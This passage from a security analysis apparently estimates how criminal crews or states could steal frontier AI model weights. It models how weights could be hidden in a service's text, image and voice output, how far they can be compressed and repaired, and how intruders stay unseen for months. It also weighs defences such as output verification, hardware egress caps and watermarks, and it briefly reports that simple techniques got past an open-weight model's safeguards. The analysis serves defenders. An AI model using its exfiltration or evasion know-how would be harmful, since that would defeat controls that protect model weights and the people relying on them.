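Here p is the chance that the defender detects the thief on a given day. The usable hidden output is the amount each account receives in a day, multiplied by the number of accounts and by the share of each answer that can carry hidden data.

One estimate for a text-only service assumes that each customer receives ten pages, or 240,000 bits, a day. The thief controls 200,000 accounts, 0.2 per cent of an assumed 100 million daily users, and can hide data in a tenth of the output. The thief can therefore extract 4.8 billion bits, or 600 megabytes, a day. At the claimed Berlin rate, the same amount would take 45 seconds. GPT-4's estimated 28.8 trillion bits would take 6,000 days, more than sixteen years, but a copy 32 times smaller would take about 188 days.

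Services that send richer media leave far more room. The table follows their assumptions about what an average customer receives each day:

| Daily output per customer | Hidden output per day | Time at full size | Time at 32 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 0.6 GB | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The text and one image | 31 GB | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The text, the image and 30 minutes of voice | 607 GB | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
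| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 23 TB | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The video row describes a hypothetical future service. The image row is much closer to what chatbots already offer, and adding one picture per customer per day makes the theft 51 times faster. As a remedy, Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model's weights on servers physically separate from those that assemble and send the finished media. A thief on the language model's server could then hide the stolen weights only in that server's output, which is mostly text.

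The chance of success depends heavily on p, for which they assume 0.1 per cent a day. They call this value highly situational and reason that a thief would adjust to keep it low. At that rate it would take nearly two years for half of all such thieves to be discovered, which is very patient work. Mandiant's median of 122 days for espionage cases corresponds to a higher daily risk, if the risk is the same every day:

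1 − 0.5^(1/122) ≈ 0.57 per cent

A value of 5 per cent a day corresponds to a median of about 14 days, which happens to be Mandiant's figure for all intruders. The three values give very different results:

| Transfer | p = 0.1% | p = 0.57% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, full size (6,000 days) | 0.25% | practically zero | practically zero |
| Text, 32 times smaller (188 days) | 83% | 34% | 0.007% |
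| Text and images, full size (118 days) | 89% | 51% | 0.24% |
| Text and images, 32 times smaller (3.7 days) | 99.6% | 98% | 83% |

On a text-only service, a careful thief succeeds five times in six, while a clumsy one who runs a 5 per cent daily risk succeeds about once in 15,000 attempts. On a service with images, the theft is 51 times faster and takes 3.7 days. This raises the clumsy thief's chance of success to 83 per cent, almost exactly the careful thief's chance on the text-only service. Even crews using their usual methods, whose daily risk was estimated earlier at 16 per cent, would have about an even chance of lasting 3.7 days.

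If the other assumptions hold, a crew would not necessarily need the habits of an espionage group, but several of those assumptions favor the thief. Running 200,000 active accounts without attracting attention is a large undertaking, and Brown and colleagues treat this number as the most a thief could control before the activity became easy to spot. With 2,000 accounts, stealing the compressed file would take 51 years through text and about a year with images. All of the percentages also leave out the difficulty of reaching the weights.

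The fixed value of p is the most doubtful part of the model. Its creators acknowledge that it does not account for the possibility that moving data faster makes a thief easier to detect. In the model, a thief using the image service hides 51 times as much data each day at no extra risk, which is hard to believe. If the risk depended on the gigabytes moved instead of the days spent, the image thief would gain nothing from speed, and the 99.6 per cent would fall to 83 per cent, the same as for text. Shrinking the file would still help, because the thief would have fewer gigabytes to move.

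The dwell times behind the other two values leave out intrusions that nobody noticed, so they probably overstate the chance of detection. They also come from ordinary companies, whereas a frontier laboratory presumably watches its inference servers more closely. These errors have opposite effects, and it isn't clear which is larger.

### How far the weights can shrink

The 32-fold compression is an assumption, and nobody has shown that it works on a frontier model. Developers usually compress weights by a factor of two to four, because the compressed model must still answer users quickly. A thief can accept a much rougher copy and repair it with further training. Brown and colleagues tested this idea on two small open models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and measured the repaired copies on a broad multiple-choice exam where guessing scores about 25 per cent.

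| Model | Bits per parameter | Times smaller than at 16 bits | Exam score (original) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 2.03 | 8 | 55.5 (56.5) |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 1.15 | 14 | 54.9 (56.5) |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.58 | 28 | 48.4 (56.5) |
| 7 billion parameters | 3.01 | 5 | 65.5 (70.5) |
| 7 billion parameters | 2.26 | 7 | 61.2 (70.5) |
| 7 billion parameters | 1.5 | 11 | 48.5 (70.5) |

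The smaller model lost only 1.6 points on the exam at 14-fold compression, which the paper rounds up to 16-fold. The damage may be somewhat greater than the exam score suggests, since the repaired model also became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary web text. At 28-fold, the closest test to the assumed 32-fold, it lost about a quarter of its advantage over guessing. The larger model lost nearly half of its advantage even at 11-fold.

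The larger model may have done poorly because the researchers retrained it on only 50 million tokens, compared with a billion for the smaller one. They have some evidence that big models compress better: the compressed weights of a 70-billion-parameter model stayed close to the originals even at 160-fold compression. But they lacked the resources to test that model's abilities fully, and a model with numerically close weights may not perform as well. A frontier model is also more than twenty times larger than even this model, so these results don't show how well it would compress.

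The conclusion about text depends more on the 32-fold figure than the conclusion about images, because only theft through text needs extreme compression to be at all practical. At the 14-fold compression that worked well on the smaller model, stealing GPT-4 would take about 430 days through text and eight and a half days through images. At fourfold, the ratio of the published 4-bit version of Kimi K3.1 Pro, it would take 1,500 days through text and 29 days through images.

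Repair also takes computing power, though far less than training a model from scratch, since a billion tokens is only about 0.01 per cent of the smaller model's original training data. For a model with trillions of parameters, it would still require a data centre and people who know how to train at that scale. A typical ransomware crew has neither, though a state client may well have both. The crew would also have to compress the weights before sending them out, and the model of the theft leaves out this work, which might give the intruder away.

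Defenders can try to make the weights harder to compress. Brown and colleagues improved resistance to compression by 3 to 10 per cent, which would lengthen a 188-day theft to about 193 to 206 days. They also tried changing the weights regularly without changing the model's behaviour, so that fragments taken at different times would not fit together. A capable thief could undo much of this for a single layer, although recovering the whole model looked considerably harder. Brown and colleagues prefer a forensic watermark, which helps to trace a stolen copy but doesn't slow the theft.

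### Checking that answers are genuine

A more promising way to slow the theft is to reduce the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. The simplest filters search for odd-looking strings or for text to which a language model assigns a low probability, but a capable thief can evade both. Rinberg and colleagues propose checking the answers against the model itself.

A language model chooses each token partly at random, but the random numbers come from a formula with a known starting value, called a seed. Anyone with the same model, prompt and seed should therefore get almost the same answer, though small rounding differences between machines occasionally change a token. The researchers measured how often this happens in honest runs, so that a trusted server can repeat the calculation and flag choices that rounding doesn't explain. To hide data in an answer, a thief has to change some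 of the token choices, and only changes small enough to pass for rounding will go unnoticed. Checking an answer takes less computing time than writing it, because the trusted server can process the finished text all at once instead of token by token.

They tested the method on four open models with between 3 and 30 billion parameters. On the largest, it left a thief with less than 0.5 per cent of the original capacity for hidden data, which makes the theft at least 200 times slower. For a 1 TB model on a service that sends out about 1,000 gigabytes a day, the minimum time rises from about one day to more than 200. (The paper gives the traffic as "1000Gb", which normally means gigabits, but only gigabytes produce the one-day figure.)

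The paper is inconsistent about how often the check wrongly flags an honest server. The abstract gives a false-positive rate below 10^-2, or one in a hundred, while the main text gives 10^-2 per cent, or one in ten thousand. Over a million checks, the first rate would produce up to 10,000 false alarms and the second would produce 100. A security team might be able to investigate 100 false alarms, but it would soon start ignoring them if there were 10,000.

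Extreme compression would undo much of the gain, because the estimate of 200 days assumes that the thief must move the full terabyte. A copy 32 times smaller could leave in a little over six days. But Rinberg and colleagues assume their thief can use all of the service's traffic, whereas the thief with 200,000 fake accounts receives only 0.2 per cent of it. If the check cut this thief's usable share of each answer from 10 per cent to 0.5 per cent, stealing the compressed copy through text would take 3,750 days instead of 188. At a daily risk of 0.1 per cent, the chance of success would drop from 83 per cent to about 2 per cent.

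Combining the two models this way gives only a rough estimate, but it suggests that verification would be very effective on text. The tests did not cover images, where the theft is fastest. The method also depends on keeping intruders out of the trusted server, and it does not stop a thief who copies a backup instead of using the model's answers. An Anthropic employee co-wrote the paper on the method, but the company's February report does not include output verification among its ten notable controls.

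### Shrinking the answers to lower the cap

A limit on a public service's outgoing data can't be lower than what its customers need to receive. If 100 million customers each receive ten pages of text a day, the limit must be at least 3 TB a day, which is nearly the size of GPT-4's weights. A thief who somehow used that entire limit could take the model in 29 hours. The limit would prevent a faster theft, but 29 hours is still less time than the theft would take at the Berlin rate.

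Text generally compresses better than weights, and a defender could exploit this difference by compressing answers before they leave the secure zone. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* reports that a language model adapted to the subject of the conversation made answers about eleven times smaller without losing a word, compared with five or six times for an ordinary language model. The paper proposes that a less sensitive gateway outside the secure zone could turn short messages from the main model into full answers for the customer.

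If the company compressed its answers elevenfold, it could lower the cap from 3 TB to about 270 GB a day. Stealing GPT-4's full weights would then take at least 13 days. A thief who made the weights 32 times smaller could still get them out in ten hours, so the lower cap only partly offsets the thief's compression.

Defenders could reduce outgoing data further by accepting changes to the answer. Asking the model to reword its solutions as briefly as possible made them up to 29 times smaller on competition mathematics. In the most extreme version, a small model outside the secure zone writes the answer and sends the large model inside ten yes-or-no questions about it. Only ten bits then have to leave, which is between 270 and 1,700 times less data than a full answer.

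Customers would notice the difference in quality. On harder tests, the small model solved only 7 to 38 per cent of the problems that it had first failed and the large model could solve. The large model was also given the correct answers to use in its replies, which a real service wouldn't have. On the easier tests, the small model did about as well when it answered its own questions, so much of the improvement there came from checking its work. For now, the elevenfold figure is the more realistic basis for a lower cap, but it requires the sender's and receiver's models to produce identical results, because a small rounding difference can make the message unreadable.

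### A hardware cap that holds if detection fails

A company that doesn't need to serve the public from the same machines can set a much lower cap. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft published in March. They work with the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants frontier laboratories to be able to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from several frontier laboratories contributed, though the draft says this doesn't amount to endorsement.

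In their design, everything that handles the weights directly runs inside a "weight enclave". Each enclave occupies a single site, within a larger network that has no connection to the outside world. Hardware at the enclave's boundary limits how fast data can leave. The company would still use data-loss tools, monitor for hidden messages and watch for unusual traffic. But the limit should hold even if an intruder evades all of these, because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising a theft. Anthropic's own limits, as it described them in 2025, instead relied on slowing the thief until somebody noticed.

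The draft gives no figure for the cap and lists the right threshold as an open question. By a rough calculation, the cap could be no higher than about 0.9 megabits per second if stealing GPT-4's full weights is to take at least a year. If a thief could shrink the weights 32-fold, the cap would have to be about 28.5 kilobits per second, the speed of a dial-up modem in the mid-1990s. A laboratory could plausibly still serve its own human researchers under that lower cap, which is enough to send ten pages of plain text a day to about 10,000 people, or to more than 100,000 with elevenfold compression.

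It could not serve large numbers of AI agents so easily, since each may produce far more than ten pages a day. Thiergart and colleagues recommend keeping data-hungry systems inside the enclave and removing the model's working notes from its answers before they leave. They say the approach assumes that the weights are much larger than the output leaving the enclave, and that a company for which this isn't true will need other controls.

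The cap would also obstruct legitimate work. Staff would have to use encrypted disks to move anything too large for the connection, such as a copy of the model for another site. That could make it impractical to train one model across several sites, and the disks would be worth stealing.

This design gives less protection to a company that sells access to its best model. The draft allows no publicly accessible machines on the protected network because it is written mainly for a laboratory that uses its models for its own research. A company that also sells the same model to the public has to keep another copy on inference servers that answer customers over the internet. A crew is more likely to target that copy, and capping those servers at dial-up speed would cut off nearly all of the customers.

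## How long a theft must stay hidden and what discovery can undo

A thief has to keep the defender from acting until a usable copy of the weights is out. By the estimates so far, the transfer could take a few minutes or sixteen years. The thief must also stay hidden while getting from the entry point to a machine that can read the weights, and the transfer estimates don't include that time. Whether the thief needs to stay hidden after the copy is complete depends on what the client wants the model for.

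### Fast, intermediate and slow theft

Rinberg and colleagues distinguish three kinds of theft by how long they take. A fast theft is over before any human can intervene. An intermediate one takes days or weeks, which gives the victim's response team a chance to notice and stop it. A slow one takes months or years, and by the end the model may no longer be worth having.

In the example of 10,000 servers each leaking an equal share, GPT-4's estimated 3.6 TB comes to 360 megabytes per server, or 27 seconds of copying at the claimed Berlin rate. But the thief would have to control all 10,000 servers at once, and together they would send 134 gigabytes a second. If the servers share one exit with the 3 TB daily limit estimated earlier for a text service, the file takes 29 hours however many servers send it. Fast theft therefore requires a network whose shared limit is very high or absent, and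 alarms that trigger no response until a person reads them.

The fast case suits a crew's habits. When a crew starts its ransomware on every machine in a company at once in the middle of the night, it has prepared quietly and doesn't mind the alarm that follows. Copying from many servers at once would be a similar operation. However, crews do this on office networks, which they control through the directory server. A laboratory may well run its inference servers under separate accounts, in which case control of the office network would not be enough.

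Intermediate theft is closest to what crews already do. If Rhysida's claim is right, the Berlin thieves copied data for about five days and had two more days before anyone disconnected the ministries. At the 16 per cent daily risk of discovery estimated earlier for a crew using its usual methods, about one crew in twelve would stay hidden for two weeks. A crew that left out the steps most likely to be detected would presumably do better, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

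Slow theft suits espionage groups. A ransomware crew would have to keep its access for months with no ransom coming in, unless a client paid it to wait. Rinberg and colleagues want to force every thief to go slowly. Once a company checks its model's answers for hidden data, a thief can either send data fast enough to trigger the check or stay below the threshold and take far longer. The check only flags suspicious answers, so the company still has to act, for instance by regenerating the answer before sending anything or by restricting the accounts and machines involved. If the company only files the alerts, the thief can ignore the threshold and finish in a day.

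### Discovery before the copy is complete

Brown and colleagues assume that a partial copy is worth far less than a full one, and count a theft as a failure if the defender detects it before the copy is complete. A partial copy plausibly has little value, because a language model passes every request through its layers in order, and a copy with missing layers would produce nonsense. Brown and colleagues did not test this, though, and a state with a data centre might be able to train replacements for a small missing part.

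Detection may not end the theft. The data keeps flowing until somebody cuts the connection, and a company with millions of paying customers will hesitate to take its servers offline over a single alarm. Even after being expelled, a thief who already has 60 per cent of the weights may still be able to come back for the rest if the company keeps serving the same weights, unless it also scrambles them in the way Brown and colleagues tried.

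The defender also cannot judge the loss by the number of bytes stolen. A hundred gigabytes is less than 3 per cent of GPT-4's estimated size, but it could contain most of a rough version of the whole model, because a copy compressed to be 32 times smaller would take up only about 112 gigabytes. Such extreme compression is unproven on a frontier model, but investigators could not rule it out without knowing what form the stolen data took.

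### Discovery after the copy is complete

A developer whose model weights are stolen has no remedy comparable to resetting leaked passwords or patching a software flaw. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes how a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses oversight of users and the ability to improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. A model trained to refuse harmful requests will still refuse at first, but anyone who holds the weights can often undo that training easily. That passage concerns deliberate release, and a state that stole a model would probably keep it to itself, but the developer would have just as little control over the stolen copy.

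Discovery can still harm the thief considerably. The company can find out how the intruder got in and close that route before its next model is ready. Rinberg and colleagues' design includes a tamper-evident log of every request, answer and random seed. They intend it for routine checks, but investigators could also use it to re-examine old answers and work out which accounts had received hidden data. A government that learns of the theft can warn other laboratories, name the state responsible and impose sanctions. If the stolen model is good at finding software flaws, software makers can hurry to fix those flaws before the thief exploits them. The company can also release a successor sooner, which would make the stolen copy less valuable, though the thief would still have it.

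### Marking the weights so that a copy can be traced

To accuse anyone of using a stolen model, investigators must show where the model came from. Brown and colleagues tested a forensic watermark, a signature the developer hides in the weights. They encoded 128 bits, enough to record the time and the server from which a copy came, and spread them over randomly chosen weights in one layer. Adding the watermark took a tenth of a second on one graphics processor, so a company could plausibly mark each server's copy differently.

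A thief will probably train the copy further, which could damage the watermark. The researchers therefore chose changes that further training should disturb as little as possible, then fine-tuned the marked model on 1.2 million tokens. Fewer than 3 per cent of the encoded bits flipped, and an error-correcting code recovered the full 128-bit message. They did not test whether a thief who knew about the watermark could deliberately remove it.

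This test was mild compared with the theft that the same paper describes. The researchers used a billion tokens to repair the heavily compressed copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, more than 800 times as many as in the watermark test. The paper reports no test of the watermark on compressed weights, so it is unclear whether the mark would survive the compression that makes a slow theft practical.

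Even a durable watermark identifies only the server and the date, not the culprit. Investigators also need the suspect weights to read it, and may never get them if a state runs the model only on its own closed machines. The watermark is a bigger threat to a crew that offers the model to several buyers or publishes it after a deal falls through.

### How quickly a stolen model ages

A state has little reason to steal a model if it can download an equally good one. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, already let a user avoid the developer's oversight, and sometimes its safeguards too. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by the Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of a leading Chinese open-weight model in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts. Anthropic competes with that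 model's developer, but AISI also reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open-weight models. So a state that only wants an unsupervised model gains nothing from theft except the difference in ability.

That difference is small on general measures. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight models with the best closed models available to the public, using a general index of test scores. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. This gap grows daily until a better open-weight model appears, so the 64-day gap on the day Kimi's weights came out is a better guide to ageing. Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released at the start of September, had a freely downloadable equal by 4 November. A thief who started a 200-day transfer on the day of Fable 5.1's release would finish around 20 March 2027, four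 and a half months after that equal became available.

The 200-day figure comes from Rinberg and colleagues' example of a 1 TB model on a service that checks its answers. Other estimates of the gap are more favorable to such a thief. The research group Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026 on its general index. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate is six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*), although some of the scores come from only a few tests (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). AISI's cyber tests in mid-2026 gave a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

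The size of the gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* (2026), a forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the longer gap may better reflect the difference a user would notice in real work.

| Measure | Gap | Lead left after a 200-day theft that starts on release day |
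|---|---|---|
| General ability, when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out (Raschka) | 64 days | None, 136 days too late |
| General ability, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days | None, 107 days too late |
| General ability, 2026 average (Epoch AI) | 4 months | None, about 11 weeks too late |
| Cybersecurity (AISI) | 4–7 months | Two weeks at most |
| Cybersecurity (Barry) | 6–7 months | Two weeks at most |
| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4–6 months | None, at least two weeks too late |
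| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8–10 months | Six to fifteen weeks |

By most of these measures, a theft that takes 200 days yields a model no better than one the thief could download by then or within days afterwards. A model stolen in five days keeps nearly all of its lead. Ageing therefore greatly reduces the value of a slow theft, which is the kind usually thought to be beyond a crew's reach.

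A state might, however, steal a model before its release. These gaps are all measured from the date of public release, and Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a developer holds a finished model for three months before releasing it, a thief who steals it at the start of that period gains three more months of lead.

Claude Mythos Preview gives some idea of how long such a lead lasts. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders, because it could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without human help. Fasano and colleagues report that an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had similar abilities about five months later. Mantell and Stewart still put GLM-5.3 slightly behind on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, at 160 compared with 165 for Mythos Preview. In the meantime, defenders used Mythos Preview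 to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. A thief with a copy in April could have looked for the same flaws before anyone fixed them, but would have missed most of that opportunity if the copy had arrived 200 days later.

An unreleased model is thus worth more, but a slow thief loses much of the extra value. The model would have to start almost ten months ahead of any freely available one to still have a three-month lead after a 200-day theft. An unreleased model also has no public customers, so a thief can't hide the weights in answers to them, and the company can set a much lower egress limit.

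### What a state client would need

The client needs a complete copy that it can run. Besides the weights, it needs the architecture, a data centre, and probably people who can repair a compressed model. It also needs a way to check what it is buying, since crews are known to exaggerate what they have stolen. For a released model, the client could compare the copy's answers with those of the public service. An unreleased model has no public service to compare against, so the client might have to rely on published test results or on the crew's word.

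The copy has to arrive soon enough to be useful. AI 2027's *Security Forecast*, part of a scenario about the near future of AI, rates a company's security by whether it can stop a given class of attackers from stealing its weights in under two months. The threshold is a modelling choice, but it fits fairly well with the estimates of how quickly models age. A two-month theft would use up nearly all of the 64-day lead in general ability and about a third of the lead in cybersecurity. A thief would need to send about 23 gigabytes a day to move the 1.4 TB version of Kimi K3.1 Pro in 60 days. That is a fiftieth of the claimed Berlin rate, but nearly 40 times what Brown and colleagues' thief could hide in the answers of a text-only service.

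How much secrecy the client needs after the theft depends on its aims. A government that wants the model for its own research or administration could tolerate discovery a week later, if it is willing to accept the diplomatic consequences. One that wants to use the model to find and exploit software flaws would lose part of the benefit as soon as defenders knew they had to fix those flaws quickly. One that wants to study the model for weaknesses because a rival's agencies rely on it needs the theft to stay secret for as long as those agencies use it. A client that also wants the next model needs the intruder to keep its access, or at least needs the company not to find out that there was an intrusion.

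## How intruders stay unseen for months, and which criminals have done so

Espionage groups sometimes keep access long enough to steal one model and wait for the next. In Mandiant's 2025 espionage cases, intruders went undetected for a median of 122 days, and in one set of intrusions the average was more than a year. Criminals rarely stay nearly that long, but a few have kept an operation secret for weeks when they had a reason to.

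### How espionage groups keep their access

*Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes the year-long intrusions, which Google links to suspected Chinese groups. BRICKSTORM is the intruders' main backdoor, a program that lets them return whenever they like. From March 2025 Mandiant investigated cases at American law firms, technology companies and outsourcing companies, where the intruders had gone unnoticed for an average of 393 days. This average isn't directly comparable with the 122-day median.

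The intruders mostly stayed on network devices, such as remote-access gateways, and on the machines that manage a company's virtual servers. These usually can't run the security software that monitors laptops and ordinary servers, and many companies don't have a complete list of the ones they own. Ransomware crews break in through similar devices but soon move on to the directory server, whereas a spy can learn a great deal by staying on the device. Kutscher describes intruders who used a device's built-in traffic recording to collect passwords and sensitive data, so they didn't need to touch staff computers, where they would have been more likely to set off an alarm.

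They also did little that anyone would notice, and they removed traces of their work. In one BRICKSTORM case, the intruders created an account, used it to install the backdoor and deleted the account shortly afterwards. In several others, they had already removed the backdoor, and investigators found it only in old backups. They typically worked through one compromised device and kept two or more others in reserve. At one company, they installed a new copy of the backdoor after the investigation had begun and programmed it to stay dormant until a date months later. A victim that cleaned every device it knew was compromised could easily have believed the intruders were gone.

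Another large part of the explanation is that logs expire. Kutscher says companies normally keep them for 90 days. After a 393-day intrusion, a company with that policy has lost the record of the first 303 days, including any trace of how the intruders got in. In many BRICKSTORM cases, Mandiant could not establish how they did. An AI company in that position might be unable to tell whether its weights had been stolen during the first ten months. Kutscher recommends keeping logs for much longer and copying them from network devices to central storage, which is presumably cheap compared with most of the defences an AI company needs.

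The BRICKSTORM intruders took source code, stored passwords, and the emails of developers, administrators and other key people. These can be extremely valuable, but they are mostly small compared with a frontier model. The 393 days therefore show that spies can stay hidden for a long time, but not that they can send out terabytes while hidden. Brown and colleagues' thief could hide 600 megabytes a day in a text service's answers, or about 236 gigabytes over 393 days. That is twice the size of GPT-4's weights after 32-fold compression, if such compression works, but only a fifteenth of their full size.

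### What a year of hiding costs

Hiding for a year takes skilled people and a steady supply of new tools. Yoder and colleagues never found the same copy of the backdoor, or the same internet domain used to control it, at two victims. A company that discovers the intrusion can't give others a simple fingerprint to search for, but someone has to prepare new software and infrastructure for every victim. The backdoor was also still under development. At least one intrusion began with a zero-day, and the intruders seem to have had access to a network of hijacked home and small-office routers that hid where they were connecting from.

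All these people need to be paid through months when they may have nothing to sell. The intruders copied sensitive servers mainly between 01:00 and 10:00 Coordinated Universal Time, which is 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. in Beijing. Those look like the hours of salaried staff, although they are also night-time on the American east coast, when fewer defenders are at work.

A crew would need money to cover the wait. By the earlier estimates, theft without encryption earns it roughly $22,500 to $280,000 per victim. If it could otherwise have robbed one such victim a week, it would lose between $1.3 million and $16 million over 393 days. One victim a week is only a guess, and the loss would be smaller if the crew kept robbing other companies while a few members waited. Still, even the lower sum exceeds the $1 million that RAND allows for an OC3 operation, and a state could afford either. Whether the money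 would help depends on how well criminals can hide when they have a financial reason to stay quiet.

### Cl0p's quiet campaigns

Cl0p, the crew that extorts victims through data theft alone, has profited from staying undetected. Coveware says Cl0p buys a zero-day in software that many companies use to store or transfer files, copies data from as many of them as possible before anyone notices, and only then contacts the victims. Cl0p has run five such campaigns since early 2021. The flaw used in the first reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand dollars. RAND rated crime syndicates 2 out of 5 for direct access to zero-days at scale, but a crew doesn't need many if it can buy one that works on hundreds of companies.

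The fifth campaign targeted Oracle E-Business Suite, which large organisations use to run functions such as finance and purchasing. Ukhanov, Stark and colleagues (2025), in *Oracle E-Business Suite Zero-Day Exploited in Widespread Extortion Campaign*, reconstructed the timeline:

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 July | Suspicious traffic reaches Oracle customers' servers, possibly an early attempt to break in |
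| Later in July | Oracle issues its regular security updates, and further attempts follow |
| 9 August | Earliest known use of the zero-day |
| Mid-August | Earliest data in the file lists that the thieves later send victims as proof |
| 29 September | Extortion emails start reaching executives |
| 2 October | Oracle suggests the thieves used flaws that it had patched in July |
| 4 October | Oracle releases an emergency patch |
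| 11 October | Oracle releases another patch |

The thieves had 51 days between first using the flaw and announcing themselves, or 81 if the traffic on 10 July was theirs. CrowdStrike (2025) also dates the first known exploitation to 9 August. At the 16 per cent daily risk of discovery estimated earlier for a typical crew, fewer than one in 7,000 crews would go undiscovered for 51 days. Google initially counted dozens of organisations robbed, according to CyberScoop's *Dozens of Oracle customers impacted by Clop data theft for extortion campaign*. The thieves' daily risk of discovery must therefore have been far below that of an ordinary ransomware attack.

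They kept the risk low largely by taking data from the same server they broke into from the internet, so they didn't need to spread through the victim's network. Their malware was custom-made for Oracle's system and ran largely in memory, where tools that scan files would miss it. Staying silent also had a commercial purpose because, as Ukhanov and colleagues point out, the delay lets thieves rob many organisations before any defender knows to look. A ransom note to one victim in August could have prompted Oracle to fix the flaw for all the others.

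So at least some criminals can hide for weeks when they have a reason to. But we don't know how much of the 51 days they spent inside any one victim's system. They may have finished copying a given company's data within hours and then waited, and a thief who has already left is much harder to catch than one who must send out a little data every day for six months. The case therefore suggests that a crew could steal weights quickly and keep quiet afterwards, but it is much weaker evidence that a crew could steal them slowly without being noticed.

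Cl0p may not have been the only group involved. Ukhanov and colleagues did not formally attribute the campaign, although it shared contact addresses and a style of malware with earlier Cl0p activity. CrowdStrike linked the campaign with moderate confidence to a group it calls Graceful Spider, but could not rule out that several groups had used the flaw. The exact name matters little here, because whoever waited seven weeks then sent extortion demands.

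The method has become less profitable per victim. Coveware's estimates of how many organisations paid are based on its own cases, so they may not hold for the whole industry:

| Campaign | Organisations affected | Share that paid | Implied number of payers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion, 2021 | More than 100 | About 25% | 25 or more |
| GoAnywhere, 2023 | 100–150 | Nearly 20% | 20–30 |
| MOVEit, 2023 | 2,000–3,000 | About 2.5% | 50–75 |
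| Cleo, 2024 | Several hundred | None that Coveware recorded | Unknown |
| Oracle, 2025 | Dozens (early count) | Among the lowest of the five | Unknown |

The MOVEit campaign probably still had more paying victims than any other, because it affected so many organisations. The Oracle campaign's poor result is more striking, because its victims had lost valuable business records and often couldn't work out exactly which ones, whereas Cleo's victims had mostly lost data that wasn't very sensitive. Oracle's losses should have favoured the thieves, who demanded as much as $50 million, but few victims even replied.

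Coveware expects crews to respond to falling ransoms by returning to encryption or finding other ways to make money from their access, and selling to a government would be one. The decline therefore makes a state client more attractive to crews that already know how to steal data quietly. A client that paid for a single theft would also spare them from having to persuade hundreds of reluctant victims to pay.

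### Stolen passes to cloud services

Other criminals pass as legitimate users. Many companies keep data in cloud services and let other programs connect to it using tokens, digital passes that can stay valid for a long time without anyone re-entering a password. Kutscher describes thieves who phone IT help desks to get around extra log-in checks and then collect these tokens. Others break into a software supplier, find the keys stored there and use them to enter its customers' accounts. Groups using the name ShinyHunters are closely associated with this kind of theft, and Coveware attributes most of the 2025 attacks on customer-record systems to them.

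A stolen token can make a thief look like a program the company approved. The thief may not need malware, so security software may have little to find. This resembles how espionage groups use a network's own functions. But the thieves usually take large amounts of data at once, and Kutscher advises defenders to watch for unusually large automated requests and tokens used in unfamiliar ways.

These thefts have also earned little, since Coveware found that most victims did not pay. They show that criminals can enter quietly without an espionage group's custom tools, but offer little evidence that criminals stay quiet once inside. Thieves with a token for a store containing a copy of the weights could still succeed if they copied everything before anyone responded to the alarm.

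### North Korea's patient thieves

North Korea's hackers work for a state but steal money, so they fit neither category neatly. Mandiant's 122-day median also applies to its cases of North Koreans who took IT jobs under false identities. These workers can draw a salary until someone exposes them. As employees, they have legitimate log-ins and need much less technical concealment than intruders do. Still, it seems significant that people whose income depends on staying hidden go undetected for as long as professional spies.

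The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 combined patience and speed in a different way. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). American authorities say the group steals to raise money for the regime (Radcliffe, 2026, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). North Korea denies involvement.

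Binance published its own investigation, which Greig (2026) describes in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*. The campaign began in June, when an engineer trying to install a popular AI coding tool downloaded malicious software. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the hackers had already gathered information about its developers. In September they approached another engineer with a fake job offer. During the second interview they asked the engineer to download an assignment that contained malicious code. Binance's security software missed it, and the hackers removed traces of the break-in. By 20 October they had begun moving to other devices, and on 29 October they reached the tools that control the company's cryptocurrency.

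The successful intrusion stayed hidden for one to two months, well short of the median for espionage. The attackers showed more patience in the campaign as a whole. Binance says it stopped 57 other North Korean attempts in 2026, which involved fake job offers, altered browser extensions and malware disguised as developer tools. A ransomware affiliate paid only for successful attacks would probably have moved on to an easier company after far fewer failures.

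The hackers then took the money quickly. Their first transactions moved almost $400 million and alerted Binance, but they took more than 90 per cent of the total after that. Binance says it lost valuable time because it had to work out how to revoke the hackers' access while the theft was under way. The hackers prepared quietly and then stole very conspicuously, although slow, quiet theft and fast, loud theft are commonly treated as alternatives. Someone stealing model weights could do the same on a network without a tight limit on outgoing data.

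The Binance case is weak evidence of how patient independent criminals can be. TraderTraitor's hackers have the backing of a government that can support them through months of failure and is unlikely to arrest them afterwards. They show that people who steal for money can be patient when a state supports them. A government that hired a crew could offer similar support, but it would also have to find a crew disciplined enough to use it.

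### Inside an AI developer's network

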